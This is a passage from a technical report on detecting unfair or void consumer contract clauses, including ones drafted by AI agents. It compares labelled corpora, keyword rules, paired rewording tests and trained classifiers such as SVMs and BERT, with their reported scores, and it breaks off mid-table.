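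| Model | Trained and tested on the full data | Trained and tested on the thinned data | Trained on thinned, tested on full |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.37 / 0.27 / 0.31 | 0.40 / 0.32 / 0.36 | 0.20 / 0.32 / 0.25 |
| German BERT | 0.50 / 0.27 / 0.35 | 0.51 / 0.57 / 0.54 | 0.36 / 0.38 / 0.37 |
| Multilingual RoBERTa | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.75 / 0.08 / 0.15 | 0.43 / 0.08 / 0.14 |
| German GPT-2 | 0.71 / 0.14 / 0.23 | 0.64 / 0.43 / 0.52 | 0.36 / 0.43 / 0.40 |
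| GPT-3.5 (prompt only) | 0.06 / 0.92 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 0.92 / 0.22 | not applicable |

The best F1 any model got was 0.54, on the thinned test set. On the full set, which has a realistic share of void clauses, the best was 0.40. German GPT-2 shows the effect of the base rate. It found 43% of the void clauses in both sets, but its precision fell from 0.64 to 0.36 with the removed valid clauses added back. BERT's recall should also have stayed the same, since both sets contain the same 37 void clauses, but it fell from 0.57 to 0.38. That is a difference of seven clauses, which Braun and Matthes don't explain.

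GPT-3.5 flagged 34 of the 37 void clauses in the thinned set, but it also flagged 237 of the 308 valid ones. Its F1 was 0.22, barely above the 0.19 it would have scored by flagging every clause. The version tested dates from January 2024, so this result is weak evidence of current models' performance.

The lawyers found liability clauses fairly easy to judge, because German law explicitly forbids excluding liability for negligent injury. Yet no model found more than a quarter of the void ones in the thinned test set, though the set has only about four, so the exact figure means little. Braun and Matthes suspect that the wording is the problem, because a liability clause often contains several exclusions and exceptions in one sentence. Payment and warranty clauses tend to be void for the same few reasons, such as excessive fees for late payment or too little time to report a defect, and BERT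 was better at learning these patterns.

GPT-3.5 also had to explain its answers, and it usually described a real legal problem that the clause did not have. It objected that one clause forced consumers to use the seller's local court, although the clause applied only to merchants. When Braun and Matthes changed the prompt to ask on behalf of a merchant, it answered that the clause was probably valid. In another case it relied on a rule about the cost of returning goods that had changed in 2014. It also seems to have misread that clause, which says the customer pays nothing for returns.

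### Topic and validity compared

Classifiers reach an F1 of about 0.8 on the fifty-contract version of CLAUDETTE, twice the best result on the full test set of AGB-DE. AGB-DE is in German, has longer clauses and offers far fewer unfair examples to learn from, so the gap alone doesn't prove that judging validity is harder than recognising a topic.

Based on the label counts, a program that recognised every topic perfectly and did nothing else would have an F1 of 0.97 on CLAUDETTE. On AGB-DE, it would reach only about 0.13 even if it flagged whichever main topics gave it the best score, because most clauses on every topic are valid. For example, 91% of liability clauses are unfair in CLAUDETTE, while 9% are void in AGB-DE. All 506 change clauses in CLAUDETTE are unfair, compared with one of nine in AGB-DE.

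Part of this difference must come from the contracts, since German businesses writing for German customers have more reason to follow German rules than a global platform does. But the labelling guidelines also differ, and a detector learns from them as well as from the contracts. A good score on CLAUDETTE shows that a detector can find clauses on certain topics. If an agent writes ten liability clauses and two of them go too far, an auditor needs a detector that can pick out those two, and CLAUDETTE hardly tests that.

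### Chilean and Polish labels

In Chile, Löffler, Martínez Freile and Rey Pizarro (2025), in *Predicting potentially abusive clauses in Chilean terms of services*, labelled 50 contracts in Spanish. They describe four categories of abusive clause. One covers formal faults, such as print that is too small, and they left it out of their experiments because simpler software can check it. The other three contain 20 classes between them:

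- illegal clauses, which break a specific law (six classes);
- dark clauses, which match a list in Chile's consumer law and which courts presume abusive (six classes);
- gray clauses, which may violate the general requirement of good faith (eight classes).

Dropping very short clauses left 5,209, of which 20.3% were potentially abusive. One expert labelled each contract, a second reviewed the labels, and they settled differences by discussion. This may well produce better labels than one person working alone, but it provides no measure of how often the experts would agree if they labelled separately.

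Labels in the illegal category depend on which laws the annotators know. The experts would have missed that one company's terms broke Chile's insolvency law if they hadn't happened to know bankruptcy law. Löffler and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed violations in fields they knew less well. A label of "fair" can therefore mean only that the annotator saw nothing wrong, and this is probably true of other corpora too.

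The line between dark and gray is also partly a matter of opinion. The experts labelled a clause dark if it let a company change its terms without notice, and gray if it required, say, a month's notice. They write that a stricter lawyer might call both dark.

These categories give some further evidence that open-ended judgements are harder to learn. An SVM using word frequencies scored 0.85 on illegal clauses, 0.79 on dark ones and 0.70 on gray ones (macro-F1, averaged over abusive and acceptable clauses). There were slightly more gray examples than dark ones, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the drop from dark to gray. But the best pretrained models almost closed that gap, scoring 0.80 on dark clauses and 0.79 on gray ones.

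*Evaluation of Few-Shot Learning for Classification Tasks in the Polish Language* (2024) uses a Polish dataset called PAC, which labels each clause as abusive or safe. One of the paper's prompts defines abusive clauses as consumer terms that the parties did not negotiate individually. This definition covers only half of the European test, and taken literally, it would make every standard term abusive.

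*A Corpus for Multilingual Analysis of Online Terms of Service* also covers Polish, along with English, German and Italian. Its 100 documents are 25 contracts, each in four languages, so they contain much less variety than 100 separate contracts. Drawzeski, Galassi and colleagues, who built the corpus, also tried copying labels automatically from one language to another by matching similar sentences. This saves lawyers' time, but it works only if the translation has the same legal effect as the original.

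### How labels age and whom they favour

Labels can become wrong when the law changes. The German labels reflect the law of 2021 to 2023, and CLAUDETTE's grades depend on what the Court of Justice had decided when the annotators worked. In a thesis on detecting unfair clauses with language models, Panarelli notes that a change in the law would mean relabelling the data and retraining the models. The contracts also become outdated. The first fifty include the terms of Musical.ly, an app that became part of TikTok in 2018.

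Researchers still use the old fifty-contract corpus. *Text to Trust* (2025), which compares ways to fine-tune models, uses it but keeps only as many fair clauses as unfair ones. The description suggests that the test set is balanced in this way too. If so, precision will be much higher than it would be on a real contract. The precision of the detector in the first worked example would rise from 64% to 94% if half the sentences were unfair.

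The labels also favour consumers. Braun and Matthes acknowledge this bias in their own labels, since their annotators work for consumer protection organisations and their rule for doubtful cases also favours consumers. CLAUDETTE's always-unfair categories have a similar effect. This is reasonable for a first search, because a lawyer can dismiss a false alarm but never sees a missed clause. But it would be a mistake to report the number of flags as the number of unlawful terms an agent wrote, because a company's lawyer would contest many of the flags and some courts would agree.

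Another problem is that some models may have seen the labels during training. Hazy Research's *unfair_tos*, the public page for the LegalBench version of CLAUDETTE, offers 3,850 samples under an open licence, so any language model trained on web data since its release may have read both the clauses and their labels. AGB-DE has been public since June 2024. GPT-3.5's training data ended in 2021, so it cannot have learned the AGB-DE labels, but newer models may have. A high score on either corpus could therefore be partly due to memorisation, which won't help a model judge new clauses written by agents. The safest test for an auditor is a set of labelled clauses that has never been online.

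### The missing corpus of AI-written clauses

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public collection of AI-written clauses that lawyers have labelled for fairness. Three recent projects cover parts of what it would need:

- *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) evaluates clauses of 22 types that language models wrote. It scores them on nine aspects of drafting, including risk allocation, and prevents high scores elsewhere from hiding a critical legal defect. But good drafting can serve one side only. A watertight renewal clause with a 90-day deadline might be excellent work from the gym's point of view.
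- *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) takes existing contracts, including those in CUAD, and has an AI system plant contradictions in them. Some of the changes conflict with the law and could make a clause unenforceable. The labels record what the system planted, and another round of AI prompts checks them.
- *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) connects the terms of large platforms to the categories in an EU database about content moderation. Those categories describe harms such as a platform might act against, so they don't show whether a term is fair to the customer.

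An auditor who wants fairness labels for an agent's clauses will probably have to pay for them. At the German rate, having one lawyer label each of 1,000 clauses would cost about €29,000. If 4.8% of the clauses were unfair, the auditor would have 48 unfair examples. A detector that found 38 of these would have a measured recall of 79%, but with so few examples the true recall could easily be from 66% to 88%.

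## Keyword rules and why rewording defeats them

A lexical rule flags any sentence that contains listed words, phrases or patterns. Anyone who knows the usual wording of a bad clause can write one. Unlike a trained classifier, a lexical rule needs expensive labels only to measure how well it works.

### Building a rule

Suppose an auditor wants to find automatic renewals like the gym's. The simplest rule is a word list that flags any sentence containing "renew". It also flags "You can renew your locker key at the desk", so the auditor might ask for the phrase "automatically renew" instead. But that phrase misses "renews automatically" and "automatic renewal". A proximity condition fixes this by accepting any form of the two words, in either order, if they are close together. The rule now flags "Your membership will not renew automatically", which is good news for the member, so the auditor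 adds a negation condition. The finished rule flags a sentence if

- a form of "renew" appears within three words of "automatic" or "automatically", and
- neither "not" nor "never" appears in the two words before the match.

The position of "not" matters because a rule that excluded every sentence containing the word would miss "The membership shall automatically renew if the member does not object."

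In *Clause Topic Classification in German and English Standard Form Contracts*, Braun and Matthes (2022) built keyword rules like this to recognise the topics of clauses in online shops' terms. For each topic, consumer lawyers listed words that indicate it, words that must appear together, and words that rule it out. The program first reduced each word to its dictionary form, so that "renews" and "renewed" counted as the same word.

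On German contracts, the rules found 80% of the topic labels, the same share as logistic regression, a simple trained classifier. But only 77% of the topics the rules assigned were right, compared with 95% for the classifier. On English contracts, the rules had 76% precision and 69% recall, and their F1 was only 0.43 for narrower subtopics such as delivery costs. The German lists consisted mostly of compound nouns like *Widerrufsrecht* (right of withdrawal), which are distinctive of their topics. English usually expresses the same idea in several ordinary words that also appear in other contexts.

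Rules run almost instantly, and every flag comes with a reason, because the program can highlight the words that matched. If the law changes, someone can edit a line instead of relabelling a corpus. Rules also work where there is too little data to train a model. Braun (2021), in *Automated Semantic Analysis, Legal Assessment, and Summarization of Standard Form Contracts*, had only seven void clauses in English but could still write rules for English contracts.

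The group behind CLAUDETTE started with a rule-based tool, uTerms, before turning to trained classifiers. In *The Empire Strikes Back*, Micklitz, Palka and Panagis report that their rule-based software flagged every potentially unfair clause that human readers found in their corpus. They caution that other readers might have picked different clauses. Perfect recall also means little without a precision figure. In *Automated Detection of Unfair Clauses in Online Consumer Contracts*, Lippi, Palka and colleagues (2017) call these results promising but say the approach is labour-intensive and struggles with the varied, fast-changing language of online terms.

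### Twelve telling word pairs

A trained classifier can suggest words for a rule. Lippi and colleagues examined their classifier, which weighs the words in a sentence, and listed the twelve word pairs that best separated unfair sentences from fair ones. Six often describe a power of the company ("reserves the", "the right", "right to", "we may", "terminate your" and "sole discretion"). Three make a term broad ("any time", "at any" and "for any"), and "liable for" belongs to liability clauses. The other two, "these terms" and "the services", could appear almost anywhere in a contract. Lippi and colleagues conclude that the vocabulary of unfair clauses is quite general and occurs across categories and companies.

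A short rule therefore looks promising, such as one that flags any clause containing "discretion" or "any time". *Efficient Prompt Optimisation for Legal Text Classification with Proxy Prompt Evaluator* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) prints four labelled clauses from CLAUDETTE, which are enough to try the rule by hand.

| Clause | Label | Matching words | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammarly pays the arbitration fees for smaller claims "at your request" | Fair | None | Correctly ignored |
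| Buying from third parties through Yelp is "at your own discretion and risk" | Fair | "discretion" | False alarm |
| TikTok users may cancel "at any time", and its owner ByteDance may terminate their accounts under the terms | Unfair | "any time" | Caught |
| Anyone downloading or using a Microsoft application accepts its terms | Unfair | None | Missed |

The rule flags two clauses, one of them unfair, so its precision is 50%. It finds one of the two unfair clauses, so its recall is also 50%. Both figures are about what you would get by tossing a coin for each clause.

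Even the correct flag is accidental, because "any time" in TikTok's clause describes the user's right to cancel, while the unfair part is ByteDance's right to terminate. If TikTok deleted the user's right, the clause would be worse for users, but the rule would no longer flag it. If the two parties swapped places, ByteDance could cancel at any time and the user could terminate only under the terms. The rule would give the same result because the words would be the same, even though the company would have much broader power.

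A rule that flags any clause containing one of the twelve word pairs does better. It flags TikTok's clause for "any time", "at any" and "terminate your", and Microsoft's for "these terms". It doesn't flag Grammarly's clause or Yelp's, which has "own discretion" rather than "sole discretion". The rule classifies all four clauses correctly, so it needs a harder test. Lippi and colleagues give another 20 labelled clauses in their annotation guidelines, 15 of them potentially or clearly unfair.

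| Rule | Unfair clauses caught | Fair clauses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| "discretion" or "any time" | 5 of 15 | 0 of 5 |
| Any of the twelve word pairs | 10 of 15 | 2 of 5 |

The longer list doubles recall but causes false alarms. It flags Dropbox's exemption for consumers whose law gives them "the right to" sue at home, and a Microsoft clause that applies the customer's local law to "these terms". It also misses Rovio's arbitration clause, which the short rule catches, because the clause contains "at Rovio's discretion" without the word "sole". Both rules miss Spotify's acceptance-by-use clause and Amazon's arbitration clause. These clauses are textbook examples from the corpus that supplied the word pairs, so the longer list would probably do worse on contracts from elsewhere.

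### One renewal clause in five wordings

The renewal rule is more careful than either of these lists because it has proximity and negation conditions. The table shows the rule applied to a renewal clause for the gym and to four ordinary rewordings. All five allow the gym to charge for another year unless the member acts 90 days before the term ends, assuming the contract does not define "notice" unusually.

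| Version | Wording | Renewal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "The membership shall automatically renew for a further year unless the member gives notice at least 90 days before it ends." | Caught |
| Plain language | "Your membership continues for another year unless you tell us at least 90 days before it ends." | Missed |
| Passive voice | "Unless notice is given at least 90 days before it ends, the membership will be renewed automatically for a further year." | Caught |
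| Default with an opt-out | "Members are enrolled for a further year by default and may opt out until 90 days before the current year ends." | Missed |
| Two sentences | "Members who want to leave must tell us at least 90 days before their membership ends. All others stay for a further year." | Missed |

The rule catches the passive version because it matches the two words in either order. The other three versions contain neither word. The two-sentence version would be hard for any program that checks one sentence at a time, because its first sentence looks like an ordinary notice requirement and its second contains no deadline.

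The rule fails because it tests wording, while the harm depends on what each party may do and what it costs them. At the earlier price of 40 a month, a member who decides to leave after month 10 owes 560 under all five versions. English has many ways to impose that charge, and a writer who prefers plain language will choose one of them without thinking about a detector.

Contracts written by people vary in the same way. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) describes a system that learned written rules for ContractNLI, a dataset about what confidentiality agreements require. One rule is that two differently worded clauses can impose the same duty. The rule's examples include treating "oral or written form" as covering information conveyed verbally, and "Recipient" as the same party as "Receiving Party".

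The obvious remedy is to add synonyms. Suppose the auditor adds "further year" and "another year" to the renewal rule as phrases that trigger a flag on their own. The rule now catches all five versions. But the gym's contract might also contain these four harmless sentences:

- "Your membership will not renew automatically."
- "We will ask you whether you want to stay for another year."
- "Members who want a further year can sign a new agreement."
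- "The rowing machines are under guarantee for another year."

The original rule ignores all four, while the extended rule flags the last three. The extension raises recall from 2 of 5 to 5 of 5, but it also raises the false alarm rate from 0 of 4 to 3 of 4 and lowers precision from 100% to 63% (5 of 8). The sentences are invented, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size. The auditor could remove these false alarms by adding conditions, such as requiring "unless" nearby, but the rule would then miss the opt-out version and the version split across two sentences. Each repair fits sentences the auditor has already seen, and the next draft may contain different ones.

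### Rules that compare numbers

Braun's rules for German contracts avoid some of this trouble by checking figures. The program identifies the topic of a clause, then extracts a figure and compares it with a legal limit. For example, it marks a clause void if the late payment fee is above €2.50.

Wording still matters, but less. Consumers must have at least fourteen days to withdraw from a purchase, and a rule that compared only the numbers would reject "two weeks" because two is less than fourteen. Braun's program therefore converts weeks into days. It counts a month as 28 days, the shortest a month can be, so a clause granting "one month" would fail a 30-day minimum.

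Without a figure to compare, Braun has to go back to word lists. A delivery clause counts as void if it gives no definite time and contains a vague word such as "approximately" or "several".

| Rules | Void clauses caught | Valid clauses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment (compare fees and interest with limits) | 60 of 84 | 2 of 43 |
| Delivery time (look for vague words) | 4 of 6 | 7 of 27 |
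| All rules | 85 of 129 | 12 of 152 |

Almost all of the late-payment rules' flags were correct, while most of the delivery rule's flags were wrong. The comparison is rough because there were only six void delivery clauses, but it fits the idea that a rule works better when it measures the harm directly. The rules also missed some clauses that were void for reasons no rule covers, which Braun saw often among payment clauses.

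Overall, the rules had 88% precision and 66% recall on a set of clauses of which 46% were void. In the contracts that Braun labelled in full, only 22 of the 144 clauses on these topics (15%) were void. With the same recall and false alarm rate, precision on those contracts would be about 60%.

Coverage is a bigger problem. Those 144 clauses were only 15% of the contracts' clauses, and the other topics contained 51 of the 73 void clauses, which even perfect rules would have missed. A trained model in the same thesis covered every topic and scored 90% on both precision and recall, but it could not provide reasons for classifying a clause as void.

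To detect lock-in, an auditor could write similar rules for notice windows, exit fees and minimum terms. The program would still have to find each figure and work out what it refers to. In a gym contract, "90 days" could be the deadline for cancelling, the length of a free trial or the time the gym allows itself to answer complaints.

### Testing with pairs of clauses

Precision and recall on a fixed set of clauses don't show whether a detector responds to effect or to wording. A paired test does, by changing one and holding the other as steady as possible. It has two halves:

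- rewordings that keep the effect of a clause, after which the detector should give the same label;
- small edits that change the effect enough to change the correct label, after which the detector's label should change too.

The renewal table is already the first half of such a test. The original renewal rule still flags one of the four rewordings. The second half uses three small edits to the original clause. Changing "shall automatically renew" to "shall not automatically renew" removes the renewal, and the rule correctly stops flagging the clause. Changing "unless the member gives notice" to "if the member gives notice" gives another year only to members who ask for one, but the rule still flags the clause. Changing "90 days" to "9 days" gives members almost the whole year to decide, and the rule flags that too. If the auditor decided beforehand that nine days would be acceptable, the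 rule passes one of the three edits.

The scores for rewordings and edits should be read together, because a program that flags everything would pass all the rewordings and none of the edits. A program that answered at random would pass about half of each. The test should also start from clauses that the detector labels correctly. Otherwise, a program that misses a renewal in every wording would get a perfect score for consistency.

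Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, gave language models the facts of human-rights cases and asked whether a state had violated a particular article of the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording the question without changing its meaning altered the verdict in 13.8% to 23.3% of cases, depending on the model. Asking about a different article altered it in 31.0% to 58.6%. The rewording test was needed to show that some of the verdict changes in the second group are probably due to instability.

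Two different articles can correctly lead to the same verdict, so an unchanged answer is not always a mistake. Sadhu and colleagues therefore ran a further test using only cases where the correct answers differed. An auditor who edits a contract likewise needs to check that the edit changes the correct answer, since cutting a notice window from 90 days to 85 barely affects fairness. In the human-rights cases, Sadhu and colleagues reworded the question, not the legal text. With confidentiality agreements, they changed the obligation they asked about and did not test rewordings.

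Two other projects cover only edits that change a text's effect. *Better Call CLAUSE* plants ten kinds of flaw in contracts. None is a harmless rewording, so its scores can't show whether a model detects changes in effect or flags any unusual wording. A lawyer confirmed that the categories were realistic, but three language-processing experts who were not lawyers checked the individual edits. They accepted 98.6% of a large sample as real contradictions.

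Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, made 373 small edits to Quebec statutes in French, such as changing *doit* (must) to *peut* (may). On average the original and edited sentences had 93% of their words in common. Baral used them to test programs that score how well a rewritten text preserves the meaning of the original. For each program, Baral compared the drop in score after an edit with the drop for an unrelated sentence:

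share of range = (score for identical text − score for edited text) / (score for identical text − score for unrelated text)

The score is the drop in similarity caused by an edit, as a share of the drop for an unrelated sentence. A program that ignored the edit would get 0, and one that treated the edited sentence as unrelated would get 1. One version of BERTScore, a widely used similarity measure, gave 1.000 to identical sentences, 0.982 to edited ones and 0.193 to unrelated ones, so its share was 0.018 / 0.807, or about 0.02. The seven similarity measures of this type all scored below 0.04, and simple word overlap scored 0.08. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did far better, at 0.67. Baral warns that such models train on many similar contrasts, so this one may have recognised the form of the edits rather than their legal consequences.

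The type of edit also affected how much the scores changed. Averaged over 13 scoring methods, removing a negation changed the score by a third of the range, while swapping "insurer" and "insured" changed it by only 3.5%. There were only 14 of these swaps, but they most closely match the TikTok example, where the same words give a power to the other party.

Baral acknowledges that the test has no meaning-preserving rewordings and leaves them for the next version. As of early December 2026, no published test appears to apply both halves to unfair contract terms. Such a test would be useful for trained detectors as well as keyword rules, since Lee and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which trained detectors were also highly sensitive to phrasing.

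An auditor who builds such a test will need a lawyer to check the pairs. "Tell us" might allow a phone call where "give notice" requires a letter, which would make the plain-language version of the renewal clause slightly more favorable to the member than the original. A similarity score can't replace the lawyer, because Baral's results suggest it would accept "may" in place of "must".

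## Training a classifier on labelled clauses

A trained classifier learns which words matter from labelled sentences, whereas a keyword rule depends on its writer to choose them. The classifier gives each word or phrase a weight, so it can combine several weak clues, such as "we may", "from time to time" and "without notice", none of which would justify a flag alone.

To build a classifier, an auditor divides the labelled contracts into groups, turns each sentence into numbers and fits a model to the labels. The auditor then chooses the score above which the classifier flags a sentence, and tests the classifier on contracts not used to build it.

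### Splitting by contract

The auditor trains the model on a training set, compares settings on a validation set, and keeps a test set for one final check. Each contract should go entirely into one set, because companies repeat their phrasing. Suppose one gym's terms contain "We may change these rules at any time" and "We may change our opening hours at any time." If the first sentence is in the training set and the second is in the test set, the classifier can score well by memorising that gym's phrasing, which won't help it with another gym's contract.

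*Text to Trust* reports an F1 of 0.89 for a trained classifier, but it apparently split its balanced sample clause by clause, so this score can't be compared with tests on whole unseen contracts. *LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021), a set of legal tests for language models, splits the fifty-contract CLAUDETTE corpus by date, using contracts from 2006 to 2016 for training and contracts from 2017 for testing. This is closer to how people use a detector.

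### Turning a sentence into numbers

The simplest method lists every word in the training set and records which of them a sentence contains. TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency) also gives rare words more weight:

value of a word = *t* × log(*N* / *n*)

Here *t* is the number of times the word appears in the sentence, *N* is the number of training sentences and *n* is the number of those that contain the word. Suppose there are 10,000 training sentences, with "discretion" in 100 of them and "the" in 8,000. Using natural logarithms, one "discretion" is worth log(100), or 4.6, while three uses of "the" are worth 3 × log(1.25), or 0.67. (Software packages use slightly different versions of the formula.)

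Counting single words ignores their order, so "The gym may sue the member" and "The member may sue the gym" would get identical numbers. Programs usually also count pairs of neighbouring words, and sometimes triples. The pair "gym may" appears only in the first sentence, so the two sentences get different numbers.

### Fitting a support vector machine

A linear support vector machine (SVM) multiplies each of these values by a learned weight and adds up the results:

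score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The x's are the TF-IDF values, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The program flags a sentence if its score is above zero. Suppose "discretion" has a value of 4.6 and a weight of 0.3, "we may" has a value of 3.0 and a weight of 0.2, and b is −1.5. A sentence containing both scores 1.38 + 0.60 − 1.5 = 0.48, so the program flags it. A sentence containing "we may" but not "discretion" scores 0.60 − 1.5 = −0.9, so the program doesn't flag it.

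Training finds the weights that make this total as small as possible:

½(w₁² + w₂² + …) + C × Σ max(0, 1 − y × score)

The sum covers all training sentences, and y is +1 for an unfair sentence and −1 for a fair one. A sentence adds nothing if its score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1. The example sentence, if unfair, adds 0.52 even though the program flags it correctly, because its score of 0.48 is less than 1. Keeping the weights small makes the gap between the two groups as wide as possible. The setting C determines how much errors count. If C is too high, the model fits the oddities of the training contracts, so the auditor tries several values on the validation set.

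### Fine-tuning BERT

Unlike an SVM, Google's language model BERT already encodes a great deal about English before the auditor trains it. Google pretrained it to predict hidden words in a large collection of books and Wikipedia articles, which required no legal labels. The auditor then fine-tunes it on labelled clauses.

Chalkidis and colleagues describe the usual set-up. BERT turns the whole sentence into a list of numbers, and an added layer converts that list into one score, z, for each category of unfair clause. A sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns each score into a number between 0 and 1, so a z of 2 becomes 0.88. Fine-tuning adjusts the added layer and BERT's 110 million parameters to bring these outputs closer to the labels.

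BERT represents each word in the context of the others, so "terminate" gets different numbers depending on who is terminating. It also learned in pretraining that different words can have similar meanings, so it may connect "your membership continues for another year" with "your membership renews", which an SVM can't do unless both wordings are in the training set. But it still needs labelled renewal clauses to learn that it should flag renewals.

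### Choosing a threshold

The usual threshold is 0 for an SVM and 0.5 for BERT, but an auditor can change it. A lower threshold catches more unfair clauses and raises more false alarms. If the output *p* were a reliable probability that a sentence is unfair, the auditor should flag the sentence when

p > a / (a + m)

where *a* is the cost of checking a false alarm and *m* the cost of missing an unfair clause. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold should be 1/11, or about 0.09. In practice, a model's outputs may not be reliable probabilities, so it is safer to try several thresholds on the validation contracts and count the errors. Using the test contracts for this would make the final score look better than it should.

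### The 2019 CLAUDETTE experiment

Lippi and colleagues (2019) tested eight systems on fifty contracts. They held back each contract in turn for testing, trained each system on four-fifths of the other contracts, and used the remaining fifth to choose settings.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SVM using words and word pairs | 0.729 | 0.830 | 0.769 |
| Eight SVMs, one per category | 0.806 | 0.779 | 0.784 |
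| SVM comparing grammar trees | 0.777 | 0.718 | 0.739 |
| Convolutional neural network | 0.729 | 0.739 | 0.722 |
| LSTM neural network | 0.696 | 0.723 | 0.698 |
| One SVM labelling sentences as a sequence | 0.759 | 0.778 | 0.758 |
| Eight sequence SVMs, one per category | 0.848 | 0.720 | 0.772 |
| Vote among the five SVM systems | 0.828 | 0.798 | 0.806 |

(These are averages over contracts, so F1 differs slightly from the harmonic mean of the two columns before it.)

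The second-best system, after the vote, was the set of eight SVMs, which flags a sentence if any of the eight does. In a contract with 200 sentences, 20 of them unfair, it would find about 16 of the unfair ones and raise 4 false alarms. The single SVM would find 17 but raise 6 false alarms. Lippi and colleagues put the eight SVMs on their public website because the vote was only slightly better and much less efficient. An auditor could also add a ninth SVM for renewal terms without changing the other eight.

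The SVM that compared grammar trees, which show how a sentence divides into phrases, did worse than the SVMs that used words. This fits the finding from the same experiment that a few stock word pairs separate unfair sentences from fair ones. The two small neural networks also did worse, and Lippi and colleagues suggest they may have had too little training data. These networks had to learn about language from fifty contracts, whereas BERT had already learned about it in pretraining.

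### The 2025 rerun on 142 contracts

Panarelli and colleagues used the larger CLAUDETTE corpus to repeat the tests by Chalkidis and colleagues, with 85 contracts for training, 35 for validation and 22 for testing. They also tested prompted models, but the table covers only trained ones. The table gives micro-F1 (all decisions pooled) and then macro-F1 (the average over categories), as percentages.

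| Model | 50 contracts (Chalkidis and colleagues) | 142 contracts (Panarelli and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with SVM | 94.7 / 75.0 | 94.9 / 61.0 |
| BERT | 95.6 / 81.3 | 95.6 / 75.3 |
| Legal-BERT | 96.0 / 83.0 | 95.6 / 76.9 |
| CaseLaw-BERT | 96.0 / 82.3 | 95.9 / 77.9 |
| DeBERTa | 95.5 / 80.3 | 95.8 / 77.8 |

Legal-BERT was pretrained on laws, court cases and contracts, and CaseLaw-BERT on 3.4 million American court decisions. DeBERTa, an improved general-purpose version of BERT, almost matched CaseLaw-BERT on the larger corpus, so legal pretraining doesn't seem essential.

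The micro-F1 scores are all about 95, but they understate the difference between the SVM and the BERT models because they count "fair" as a category, and 92% of the sentences are fair. A program that labelled every sentence fair would have a micro-F1 of about 92 without finding any unfair clauses. Its macro-F1 would be about 10, because it would score zero in nine of the ten categories. The SVM's micro-F1 of 94.9 is only about three points above that program's, and its macro-F1 of 61.0 is 17 points below CaseLaw-BERT's.

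Even macro-F1 includes the easy "fair" category, as the individual scores show:

| Category | CaseLaw-BERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Jurisdiction | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Choice of law | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Contract by using | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Unilateral change | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Unilateral termination | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Limitation of liability | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Content removal | 0.67 | 0.70 |
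| Privacy included | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Arbitration | 0.56 | 0.67 |

CaseLaw-BERT's reported macro-F1 is 0.78, the average of its ten scores. Without "fair", the average is 0.76. Both figures may also be slightly too high, because Panarelli and colleagues trained each model five times and reported the run that did best on the test contracts. Chalkidis and colleagues chose the run by its validation score, which avoids this problem.

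All the models have a lower macro-F1 on the larger corpus. Panarelli and colleagues point out that this corpus covers more varied businesses and has one more category. The SVM lost 14 points, while the BERT models in the table lost 2.5 to 6, so pretraining seems to help more when contracts vary more.

BERT models also need little compute. Training CaseLaw-BERT took 17 minutes on two ordinary graphics cards. Classifying a clause takes one or two milliseconds, so the model could check all 37,895 sentences in the corpus in about a minute.

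### Matching a clause against written reasons

An SVM or BERT can flag a termination clause without giving a reason. A memory network is a neural network that can retrieve texts from a store. Ruggeri and colleagues filled the store with reasons written by their legal experts, including 28 for termination clauses and 8 for arbitration clauses.

The network turns the clause and each reason into lists of numbers, then gives each reason a weight between 0 and 1 based on how well it matches the clause. It multiplies each reason's list by its weight, adds up the results, attaches the total to the clause's list and classifies the combination. The reasons with high weights serve as the explanation.

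Ruggeri and colleagues trained one version only on the fair and unfair labels. For another version, they also told the network which reasons applied to each unfair clause. During training, this version paid a penalty for every pair of a correct and an incorrect reason:

penalty = max(0, 0.5 − weight of correct reason + weight of incorrect reason)

With weights of 0.7 for the correct reason and 0.4 for the incorrect one, the penalty is 0.2. It disappears once the incorrect reason's weight falls to 0.2.

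The table compares this version with an SVM on 100 contracts. The last two columns show how often the network's top reason was correct when it used at least one reason, and how often a program that always gave the most common reason would be correct.

| Category | SVM, F1 | Memory network, F1 | Clauses where it used a reason | Top reason correct | Most common reason correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
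| Arbitration | 0.350 | 0.526 | 55% | 74% | 70% |
| Unilateral change | 0.673 | 0.665 | 87% | 85% | 84% |
| Content removal | 0.538 | 0.606 | 15% | 38% | 55% |
| Limitation of liability | 0.636 | 0.659 | 17% | 32% | 68% |
| Unilateral termination | 0.636 | 0.666 | 99.8% | 39% | 39% |

The network detected arbitration clauses much better than the SVM did, and content removal clauses somewhat better. It improved only slightly on liability and termination clauses, and not at all on unilateral change clauses. The written reasons may not explain all of these gains. For termination clauses, the version trained without the correct reasons never used its store but still reached an F1 of 0.664.

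The explanations are less convincing. For three of the five categories, always choosing the most common reason would be correct about as often as the network's top choice. For content removal and liability, the network rarely used a reason, and its top choice was correct less often than the most common reason would be. These comparisons are rough because the last column covers all the unfair clauses, while the one before it covers only those where the network used a reason. Ruggeri and colleagues report higher figures when the network needs only one correct reason among those it selects, but for arbitration it selected half of all the reasons on average. An auditor could use the network's reasons as suggestions for a lawyer to check, but not as findings.

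### Moving a detector to another language

An agent may write contracts in a language for which the auditor has no labels. Galassi, Lagioia and colleagues (2024), in *Unfair clause detection in terms of service across multiple languages*, compared four ways to deal with this, using fifty contracts that each existed in English, German, Italian and Polish:

- have experts label contracts in the new language, and train on those;
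- copy the English labels onto the matching sentences of the same contract in the new language, and train on those;
- translate the labelled English contracts into the new language, and train on the translations;
- keep the English detector, and translate each new contract into English before checking it.

They used an SVM with words and word pairs throughout and kept whole contracts out of training for the tests. The table gives F1.

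| Method | German | Italian | Polish |
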